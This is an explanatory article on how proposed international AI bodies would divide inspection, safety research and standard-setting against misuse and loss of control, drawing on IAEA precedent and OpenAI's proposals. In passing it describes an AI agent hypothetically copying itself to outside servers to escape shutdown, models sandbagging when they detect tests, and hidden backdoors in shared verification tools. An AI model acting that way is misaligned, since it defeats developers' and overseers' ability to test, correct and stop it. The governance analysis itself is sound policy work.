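# How Proposals for International AI Institutions Divide the Work of Preventing Misuse and Loss of Control

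## The two threats and the jobs an international AI body can be given

International AI institutions are existing or proposed bodies through which states would jointly manage the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. Recent proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Some bodies would only publish scientific reports, while others would inspect data centres or ban certain systems. The current wave of proposals began in 2023 with a post by OpenAI and a paper by Ho and colleagues on four possible institutions. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them by function into seven models, with precedents in fields such as climate science, aviation, finance and nuclear energy.

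Two dangers recur in this literature. People may use AI to do harm, or an AI system may do unintended harm that nobody can stop. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that governments at the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognized that either could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm." An institution that works well against one danger may do little about the other.

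### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately does with an AI system. For example, a criminal group might have a model find a flaw in a company's software and write the code to exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and that people use it for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. Wasil imagines a more extreme case, in which a state instructs an advanced system to develop novel biological weapons.

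Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and that they cannot reliably stop or correct. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its servers to speed up research, and the agent, against the company's wishes, copies itself to outside machines where the engineers cannot shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term somewhat more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. By July 2026, though, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, described control-undermining behaviour as "now a major challenge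 to safety testing in practice" and as an early warning of loss of control.

The related term "accident" covers any unintended harm from an AI system, even harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice. Several papers from 2023 use it broadly enough to include loss of control.

An institution's work depends largely on who wants the harm. A state that secretly builds weapons with AI has strong reason to deceive inspectors. A developer whose system might escape shares everyone else's interest in preventing that, which is why Casper and colleagues call research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But inspections for loss of control can produce misleading results even when the developer hides nothing, because a model that can recognize a test of harmful capabilities may perform below its real ability. Researchers call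 this sandbagging.

The two threats also overlap in practice, because misuse can turn into loss of control. Suppose criminals steal the weights of a frontier model in order to attack banks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The theft and the attack are misuse, but the developer can't monitor the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these models, and users can more easily remove their safeguards and run them unmonitored. The same is true of a stolen model. If it then acts in ways the thieves did not intend, misuse has turned into loss of control, and the thieves are probably less able than the developer to stop it.

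Races between states also combine elements of misuse and loss of control. A government that fears a rival may deploy a system before its engineers know how to control it. Wasil warns that a race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks) could produce dangerous systems before the safeguards for them exist. The government deploys the system deliberately but does not intend the harm, so this is loss of control by definition. Yet the remedy is restraint between rivals who can check on each other, as in arms control. Classifying a harm as misuse or loss of control therefore does not determine which institution could have prevented it.

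### The jobs

Three jobs come up in most proposals:

- Inspection means checking by an outside body that developers or states keep the rules. The checks may take the form of audits, tests of a model, site visits or monitoring of computing.
- Safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. A body can carry it out in its own laboratory or fund it elsewhere.
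- Standard-setting means writing the rules that developers or states are expected to follow, for instance which tests a model must pass before release.

These jobs depend on one another. An inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and a standard for controlling very capable systems can be no better than the research behind it. This is a particular problem for loss of control, because some of the tests a standard would require do not yet work reliably. Casper and colleagues include among their research priorities evaluations that remain reliable even when a model can detect them. Several kinds of misuse present a different problem. For child sexual abuse material and related image abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and identify the bottleneck as standardization, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

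Other functions support these jobs. Input control limits or tracks what developers need to build AI, above all specialized chips. Software can be copied easily, but chips are physical objects that an agency can count, and Wasil reports proposals to monitor advanced chips much as inspectors now monitor uranium. A related tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run falls under special rules. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations of a computer. Scientific assessment gives governments a common account of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Sharing access gives countries that do not build frontier AI some of its benefits, which can also be a reason for them to accept the rules.

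### The organizations that proposals copy

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. States write those standards into national law and license their own airlines. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its aviation but does not certify airlines itself.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of jurisdictions with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. It is a precedent for an AI body that puts pressure on governments without having its own inspectorate.

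The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and conducts no original research. *International AI Institutions* quotes its motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The review also reports a concern that the IPCC may be hard to copy for AI, because almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded it and experts agree less about some AI risks than climate scientists do about warming.

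CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva where member states jointly fund particle accelerators that few could afford alone. It does research and has no power to inspect or regulate physics done elsewhere.

### The IAEA's two regimes, and a third

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the model that proposals for AI inspection invoke most. It does several jobs. Neighbouring clauses of its founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (reprinted in NPT Briefing Book, 2026), authorize it to run safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection against military use of nuclear material, and to set safety standards that protect health, life and property. The two powers have nearly the same scope. Both cover the agency's own projects and those it assists, and extend to a state's other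 activities only when the state asks. *The Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 2021) confirms that membership alone does not oblige a state to accept safeguards.

A later treaty separated the two. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims at nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors. It requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude binding safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Under the agency's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to nuclear explosives. The state keeps accounts of its material, inspectors take independent measurements, and the agency reports how much material is unaccounted for in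 each accounting area. The aim is to detect diversion early enough to deter it. If the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, its Board of Governors can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Wasil points out that the agency does not punish states itself; in Iran's case, economic sanctions followed its report to the Council.

Two limits of this regime matter for any AI body modelled on it. First, the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers accept safeguards only at facilities they choose to offer, so a similar AI inspectorate would inspect the most capable systems least closely. Second, accounting for declared material does not reveal a hidden programme. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in two states with comprehensive agreements in the early 1990s, the agency's Board approved a model protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information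 and broader access.

The rules on nuclear safety are less binding. One aim of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is to make "a loss of control over a nuclear reactor core" less likely. The principles bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, states may adopt them "at their own discretion". *International law and nuclear energy* (ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, 1995) drew the same distinction for the agency's standards in general and said that most of the international community was not yet willing to make the reactor standards binding.

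Parts of the safety regime are binding, however, and the IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* (2022) lists several binding conventions. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states agreed to notify one another of accidents that could have effects across borders, and they set up a framework for emergency help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 obliges its parties to report on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants, and other parties review and question those reports at meetings every three years. This review relies on national reports, whereas safeguards rely on inspectors and measurements. Each state remains entirely responsible for safety. Other international bodies can also make advisory rules binding. The IAEA's regulations for transporting radioactive material, first published in 1961, became the basis of rules that ICAO and the International Maritime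 Organization set for aircraft and ships.

So the agency does treat deliberate diversion and accident differently, but its safeguards address only misuse by states. Theft, sabotage and other malicious acts fall under a third branch, nuclear security, for which the IAEA publishes guidance and again leaves responsibility with the state (*The IAEA Nuclear Security Series*, IAEA, 2019). According to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and its Amendment*, that convention and its 2005 amendment, which entered into force in 2016, are the only binding undertakings on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. Nuclear law thus mainly separates a state's breach of its commitments, which inspectors look for under binding agreements, from almost everything else. National authorities are mainly responsible for handling both a terrorist with stolen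 plutonium and a reactor out of control. An "IAEA for AI" that faithfully copied this division would be weakest against misuse by individuals and against loss of control.

Safety and security also overlap in nuclear regulation. The *Fundamental Safety Principles* count malicious acts among the incidents that safety measures must prevent, and note that controls on access to a plant serve both purposes. Guarding model weights is a close parallel, since it keeps a dangerous system away from both thieves and people who could not control it.

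### Four questions for every proposal

The differences between proposals come out when one puts the same questions to each of them.

1. Which threat does the proposal name? Some name misuse, some loss of control, and many speak of catastrophic risk and mean both.
2. Which threat would its tools actually meet? The answer can differ from the stated aim. Tracking chips may reveal a large secret training run whatever its purpose, but it will not reveal a person who uses a finished model through an ordinary account to plan an attack.
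3. Who does each job? Inspection, safety research and standard-setting may fall to one international body, to several, to national regulators or to the developers themselves, and a proposal may leave one of them to nobody.
4. How does it divide the work? It may do so by body, by compute threshold, by membership or not at all.

One way to divide the work is to give separate organizations separate jobs, as with the IPCC and CERN. Another is to set a compute threshold, which divides training runs by size so that small developers are exempt from rules that apply to large ones. Agreements can also treat states differently according to their membership. The NPT imposes different duties on countries with and without nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could likewise reserve chips or access for countries that join. A single body that handles both threats may still divide the work internally, through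 differences in the legal force of its rules and in what its inspectors are allowed to look for, as happens at the IAEA.

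## The 2023 scheme of four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and six universities, describes four possible bodies with separate jobs (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, an AI Safety Project would do technical research, a Frontier AI Collaborative would give countries access to advanced systems, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper does not claim that this grouping is the most promising one, and it raises doubts about the viability of each body.

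The scheme treats misuse and accidents together almost everywhere. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, names chemistry research and automated software development among the capabilities that people could misuse, then warns that advanced systems may also fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. The remedies for both dangers are shared protocols, international standards for models with dangerous capabilities, and joint research. Accidents in the scheme range from a system failing in a high-stakes setting to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, and none of the four institutions has loss of control as a separate task.

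### Eight functions and four objectives

The paper lists eight functions an international body could perform before grouping them into organizations. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and four concern rules. The paper sets these functions against four objectives and marks each combination Yes, Maybe or No.

Two of the objectives are mainly about benefits and trade. For spreading beneficial technology, the authors mark consensus-building and access Yes. For harmonizing regulation, they mark only standards and help with implementation. The other two objectives deal with the dangers:

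| Function | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors | Body that would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
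| Set safety norms and standards | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The objective of safe development and use covers both misuse and accident. For example, a rule that developers must test models before release applies both to a model that could help build a weapon and to one that behaves unpredictably. The geopolitical objective concerns relations between states, above all their temptation to regulate less than their rivals do. Ho (2023), in a summary of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that the geopolitical gains from rapid AI development may make states reluctant to regulate adequately.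 In this scheme, the case for inspection therefore depends mostly on whether states can trust one another to regulate, and much less on which harm they fear.

This looks like the IAEA's division between binding safeguards and mostly voluntary safety standards, but it reflects a milder suspicion of governments. The governments Ho and colleagues have in mind may intend no harm and simply go easy on their own companies to keep up with a rival. A lax regulator can let through a model that criminals will misuse or one that its developer cannot control, so monitoring regulators would help against both.

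The most debatable entry is the No for safety research under geopolitical risk, since better methods of control would seem to make a race less dangerous. One argument for the No comes from a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Hatz (2025) reports the model in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Safety research does not remove the incentive to hurry, which may be why the scheme relies on monitoring and input control for this risk.

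The paper also lists the international efforts under way in 2023. Several forums, including the OECD and the G7, were trying to build consensus, ISO and IEC were writing technical standards, and some states restricted semiconductor exports. It lists no efforts on safety research or monitoring.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission would be an intergovernmental body that does for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its other precedents are IPBES, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, and the Scientific Assessment Panel, which studies the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. Experts would assess dual-use capabilities, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. They would also study the effects of regulation on innovation and the use of AI for sustainable development.

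Ho and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to act together once they share an understanding of the problem, and that some action may be needed before any harm occurs. In 2023 experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could pose a risk of human extinction. Ho and colleagues' argument is probably stronger for loss of control than for misuse, because some misuse was already visible, while the case for loss of control rested largely on reasoning about future systems.

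*International AI Institutions* identifies two main difficulties for a Commission, one of which is how little research there was to assess. By comparison, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. A Commission might therefore have to stimulate research before it could summarize any, for example by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework, as IPBES did. The paper also cites Bak-Coleman and others, who point out that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers on digital technologies often cannot get access to theirs.

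The Commission's other difficulty is politics. The paper calls for a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, with broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in the working groups. The IPCC strikes a similar balance by having governments approve key documents line by line, on condition that every change is consistent with the underlying scientific report. But if states nominated experts to an AI panel as they do for the IPCC, those experts would not have a discipline as robust as climate science to help them resist political pressure. Wider membership would make the Commission more legitimate but could make meaningful agreement harder.

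The 2023 paper concludes that the Commission's aim is worthwhile, but that it may fail to build consensus and that less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better. Later experience is somewhat more encouraging about participation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the interim scientific report on AI safety of May 2024, on which 30 countries collaborated, including the United States and China. A later United Nations scientific panel resembles the Commission even more closely.

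### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project is modeled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them large computing resources, skilled engineers and access to advanced models under agreements with the developers. Unlike CERN and ITER, it need not be purely intergovernmental, since much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. Because perceptions of AI risks vary around the world, its first members would probably be those most concerned about those risks, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would have to widen later for the results to influence developers everywhere.

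The economic argument for a joint project is that safety research is a public good. A method for keeping models under control helps everyone who adopts it, whoever paid for it, so each developer or state has a reason to let others pay. A joint project would collect contributions and publish its safety findings. Member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, as happens at CERN.

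The Project covers both misalignment and misuse because much of the technical work is the same. Its researchers would evaluate how reliably a model behaves and what dangerous things it can do. They would look for training methods that reduce the problems they find, and for ways to secure, monitor and respond to deployed systems. For example, they might test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A high score would suggest that criminals could use the model to attack a bank, and that the model would be better able to break out of its developer's servers if it ever acted against the developer.

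The overlap is limited, because a system that does what its user wants is less likely to cause a loss of control but more dangerous if the user is planning an attack. Preventing misuse also requires a system that refuses some instructions and a developer who controls who can use it. A project that worked only on making AI follow instructions would not address either requirement.

#### Model access and talent

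Outside researchers need access to advanced models to do useful work, but with that access they might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to build another. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse. A leak could also spread dangerous technology and make misuse easier, which would undermine part of the purpose for which the body was founded.

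Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving each team only the access it needs. Researchers who design evaluations or attack a model to find its weaknesses can often use an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing its weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, but Ho and colleagues think it may not require the newest models. Studying older models is more convincing as a way to protect trade secrets than as a way to prevent loss of control, because an older model may not show the behaviour that makes a more capable one hard to control.

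The other weakness is that the Project could hire the best safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. Those researchers might then do worse work, since they would know less about the systems they are trying to make safe. Their absence would matter most for loss of control during development, when a company's own staff may be the only people able to notice that something is wrong. Joint appointments could reduce the problem.

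Some critics doubt that a single large project suits AI safety research. *International AI Institutions* cites Kaushik and Korda, who argue that the Manhattan Project had one clear goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what their goal means and how to reach it. The objection is weaker against a laboratory like CERN, where many teams use the same machines for different experiments.

#### Research among rivals

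National AI safety institutes, which several governments founded after the scheme appeared, face a version of the access problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) notes that these institutes depend on a collaborative relationship with AI companies for access to models. Sharing what they learn with an international network could damage that relationship and make leaks more likely. International safety work has still gone ahead, in a more modest form than the Project. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a network of national bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, that has carried out joint tests. In February 2026, the network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations.

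Wider membership would bring in rival states. Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 scheme, later returned to the question of working with rivals in a paper with Bucknall and colleagues, which identifies several dangers in joint safety research. Such research may make AI more capable as a side effect. For example, training models on human feedback has improved their performance as well as their safety. Joint research may also expose national secrets or give one partner a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

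The two papers differ on how easily evaluation can be shared. Ho and colleagues, who worry about company secrets, consider it relatively easy to share because evaluators need only an interface to the model. Bucknall and colleagues worry about state secrets and place it among the more challenging areas, partly because tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive information. In a project with both American and Chinese members, work on preventing people from using AI to build weapons might therefore be harder to share than some of the work on preventing loss of control.

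### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies to acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. Its closest models are two public health organisations, Gavi, which funds vaccination in low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Member states and development programmes would pool their money, which the Collaborative could use to buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build what its members need. Commercial systems may work badly in some languages, cost too much for poor countries, or come with restrictions that prevent local developers from adapting them.

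A more speculative purpose of the Collaborative is to make AI politics less dangerous. States could receive access to its systems as a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. If a neutral coalition had its own advanced systems, falling behind in a race would also be less serious, so governments might feel less pressure to hurry. Experts could also use the Collaborative's systems to study coming threats and defend against them, for instance by repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure. The paper proposes this as protection against "misused or misaligned AI systems" and suggests it would be especially useful if training costs fell so far that many people could build dangerous models.

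However, the Collaborative would distribute the kind of technology that the other bodies are trying to contain. A general-purpose model that helps a hospital analyse its data may also help someone write malicious software. The more widely the Collaborative deploys a model, the more opportunities outsiders have to imitate it from its outputs or steal its weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Collaborative's defensive systems may pose an exceptional misuse risk. A model that can find security flaws in a power grid for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. A copied system or stolen weights could also lead to loss of control.

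The proposed remedies are a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and strict controls on where the model weights may go. The paper also considers excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that join a governance regime. These membership conditions conflict with the Collaborative's political purpose, because the excluded states may well be the ones whose participation would do most to slow a race.

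The 2023 paper cites a more ambitious precedent, the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War. According to Hatz, the plans of that period would have given an international organization control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan. Hatz cites Boudreaux and others, who argue that it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The Collaborative would have no monopoly, which makes it easier to accept but leaves it unable to stop others from building dangerous systems.

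Later work on sharing the benefits of AI separates several forms of sharing that the Collaborative combines. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources for AI development, access to finished systems, and profits. The danger of spreading technology differs among the three. Chips and training may enable a country to build its own model, while money from AI gives it no new model. Access through a monitored interface probably falls in between. A partnership that paid out profits would avoid much of the misuse risk but give members less control over the technology.

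Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do enough for poor countries. Many would first need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use AI, and other development programmes might achieve more with the same money.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The last of the four bodies would write the rules and might check whether states follow them. It could be purely intergovernmental or include companies and civil society groups. *International AI Institutions* places this body under two of its seven models, policy coordination and standards enforcement. These roughly match the two objectives Ho and colleagues give the body.

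#### Harmonizing regulation

The Governance Organization's first objective is to spread good regulation and make national rules compatible. If it agreed on a standard for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, national regulators could adopt that standard instead of developing their own. Governments that ignored it would come under pressure from those that had adopted it, and the Organization would help countries that lacked the expertise to apply it. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" names the FATF, the ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union as precedents. National authorities would enforce the standard, so the Organization would not need to inspect laboratories in this role.

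Common rules would also make trade easier. Future regulations may deny powerful AI to countries that govern it poorly, and helping countries implement the common rules would allow more of them to qualify for access.

The main problem raised in the 2023 paper is that international standard-setting is slow and frontier AI changes quickly, so the Organization might have to work with faster expert bodies. Research by von Ingersleben, summarized in *International AI Institutions*, is somewhat encouraging. It found that technical experts from the United States and China readily cooperate on technical AI standards, although their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Unreliable tests would weaken even a standard that came in time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK's AI safety institute, which said that evaluations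 could not yet certify a system as safe. A developer could therefore pass every required test with a model that was still dangerous.

The paper also doesn't say exactly which systems the rules should cover. Billions of people already use AI, and the paper proposes that the Organization concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. It notes that last year's frontier models are soon outdated and widely available. A focus on the frontier therefore suits loss of control better than misuse, because the systems hardest to control are likely to be the most capable, while a criminal may find an older model good enough. Most later proposals for international agreements use a compute threshold to decide which systems to cover. Scholefield and colleagues found figures ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and report that the thresholds would need regular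 revision as training becomes more efficient.

#### Monitoring compliance

The second objective applies where states have an incentive to undercut one another. If one country requires six months of testing before a model's release and its rival requires none, companies in the first country lose business, and its government comes under pressure to shorten the tests. Both countries might prefer that everyone test thoroughly, but neither wants to be the only one that does. If a monitor can show each government that the other is following a shared testing rule, both have less reason to abandon it. This argument holds whether the tests are for bioweapons knowledge or for uncontrollable behaviour.

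The authors describe a range of monitoring, from light to intrusive:

- States or developers could report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. They might, for example, register their large training runs.
- The Organization could review whether each country has adopted the agreed rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The FATF, the ICAO and the International Maritime Organization work in this way.
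- Inspectors could detect and visit large data centres, in partial analogy with IAEA safeguards. The authors present this as a possibility that some observers have raised, and do not firmly recommend it.

These methods would catch different failures. Self-reporting informs governments about developers willing to be open. A review of national regulation can reveal a country that has good laws but doesn't apply them. Only detection and inspection have much chance of finding a large training run that someone is trying to hide. But even if an inspector inside a data centre could confirm how much computing a developer had used, that would not establish whether the resulting model was under control.

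Greater intrusion also makes agreement harder. In arms-control agreements on AI, which the paper treats as a more distant prospect, states may fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will pass their secrets to adversaries. According to the paper, tracking the computing power that advanced AI needs offers some hope of verifying compliance. Automated monitoring, perhaps with the help of AI, might also check training runs without revealing their contents. States would probably have to negotiate such arrangements, since they could not rely on satellites or other means of observing one another from outside. Negotiations on verification succeeded with difficulty for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

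States would also need a reason to join. Many countries that are not full members of the FATF follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest. The Governance Organization could add incentives by making access to AI technology or computing resources depend on participation, and states could refuse to import AI from countries that did not meet the standards. Input control would then be a reward for cooperation as well as a restriction. The paper assigns this function to the Organization in a table but hardly develops it as a separate job. A small club of like-minded states could start sooner but might have trouble recruiting others later. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests why: Hatz reports Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not see an arrangement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

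The technology for intrusive monitoring is still not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts the scheme among several international proposals that depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade", such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. This criticism applies to data-centre monitoring that is supposed to protect secrets, but not to the whole scheme, because a body that writes standards and reviews national laws doesn't need such mechanisms.

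Rivals might be able to develop these tools together. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, since a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. States may also trust a method more if they helped design it. The main danger is that one partner could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. To reduce that risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

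## Agencies that inspect laboratories or certify states

The 2023 scheme's Governance Organization could check compliance by reviewing national regulators or by sending inspectors into data centres. Other proposals use one or both of these methods. Inspectors can observe a developer's work directly, but governments would first have to give them the right to enter AI companies' laboratories, which no international body now has. Certifying a state's regulation is less intrusive but reveals less about what happens inside the laboratories.

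### An IAEA for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) helped to start the current debate. In this short post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority over any development effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Read literally, that includes government projects as well as companies, though they did not mention military AI.

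The authority OpenAI proposed could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects it had to inspect. OpenAI suggested that companies could first adopt some of these measures voluntarily and that individual countries could then make their own rules.

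OpenAI's proposed agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave decisions such as what an AI system may say to states. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence and face no audits of this kind. OpenAI considered the risks of 2023 AI systems comparable with those of other internet technologies.

The post is vaguer about the other two jobs. It describes making superintelligence safe as an open research question that OpenAI and others are already working on, which leaves safety research with the developers. It mentions safety standards but doesn't say who would write them. It also suggests that governments might merge many existing efforts into one project, or agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with the new organization backing the agreement.

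OpenAI's proposal borrows from IAEA safeguards, which are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In nuclear law, reactor safety falls under separate, mostly voluntary standards. The inspectors OpenAI proposes would have to decide whether a company's system was safe, so the proposal in effect makes safety standards as binding as safeguards.

An agency could compare a company's declared training runs with the electricity its data centres use, much as the IAEA compares accounts of nuclear material with measurements. A large discrepancy might reveal a secret run. However, the agency would still depend on tests of a declared system's behaviour to judge whether the system was under control.

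In 2023, OpenAI was mainly concerned with loss of control. The agency it proposed would also help somewhat against misuse, since better security makes theft harder and limits on deployment can keep criminals away from the newest models. It would do nothing about criminals who use models below the threshold. A government that wants to use superintelligence against its enemies would be even harder to deal with, and Altman and his co-authors did not discuss what should happen if a state refused to admit inspectors.

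### OpenAI's restatement in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea, this time with China as a possible member. As President Trump arrived in China for talks, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States. Fox Business relayed Bloomberg's report of his remarks in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* Lehane said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that governments could build it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with AI safety institutes in other countries. Fox Business's account of the comparison mentions the IAEA's safety standards and China's membership of the agency, but not inspectors.

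It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told the same broadcaster that the two countries still had to protect themselves from each other, which would limit any agreement. He thought new cyber standards were possible because neither government wants "rogue actors" to use AI for harm. On this view, misuse by people outside government would be easier for a joint body to address.

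OpenAI's written statements put loss of control first. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should ultimately coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. They did not mention China or inspection. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory within the United States.

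OpenAI published the most detailed version, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Its two main parts are a mechanism that connects national and international standards and a common system for measuring AI progress and reporting incidents. Much of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company's warning that this could end with "humans losing practical control over AI development". According to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026), the incident standards would cover failures both in testing and after release.

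NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically lead to licensing, mandatory review before release, or approval of models. The article names eight countries in the existing networks that OpenAI wanted to use, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China. Curi nevertheless discusses the proposal alongside talks between American and Chinese officials about notifying each other of serious AI incidents. China's role in the standards work therefore remained less certain than Lehane's remarks in May had suggested.

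OpenAI changed the powers it proposed more than their purpose. Loss of control was the central concern in both years, although the later statements give misuse a clearer place. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for agencies in several countries to coordinate on both bioterrorism and self-improving AI, and the September 2026 proposal included secure channels for warning operators of critical infrastructure about vulnerabilities. OpenAI had earlier proposed an authority that could inspect laboratories and restrict deployment, but the 2026 proposal was for a network that would measure and report, with national law compelling compliance. Altman again asked for global standards when he spoke at the Security Council, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

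The newer design resembles a different part of the IAEA, the Incident and Emergency Centre, which Wasil describes as spreading information quickly in a nuclear crisis. The agency also helps countries request assistance. An equivalent for AI could keep crisis channels working and check that developers have emergency plans. This would suit loss of control better than safeguards do, because a government facing a runaway system has good reason to warn others. It would help much less against a government that causes harm on purpose, since that government has a strong reason not to report it.

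### Certifying governments instead of companies

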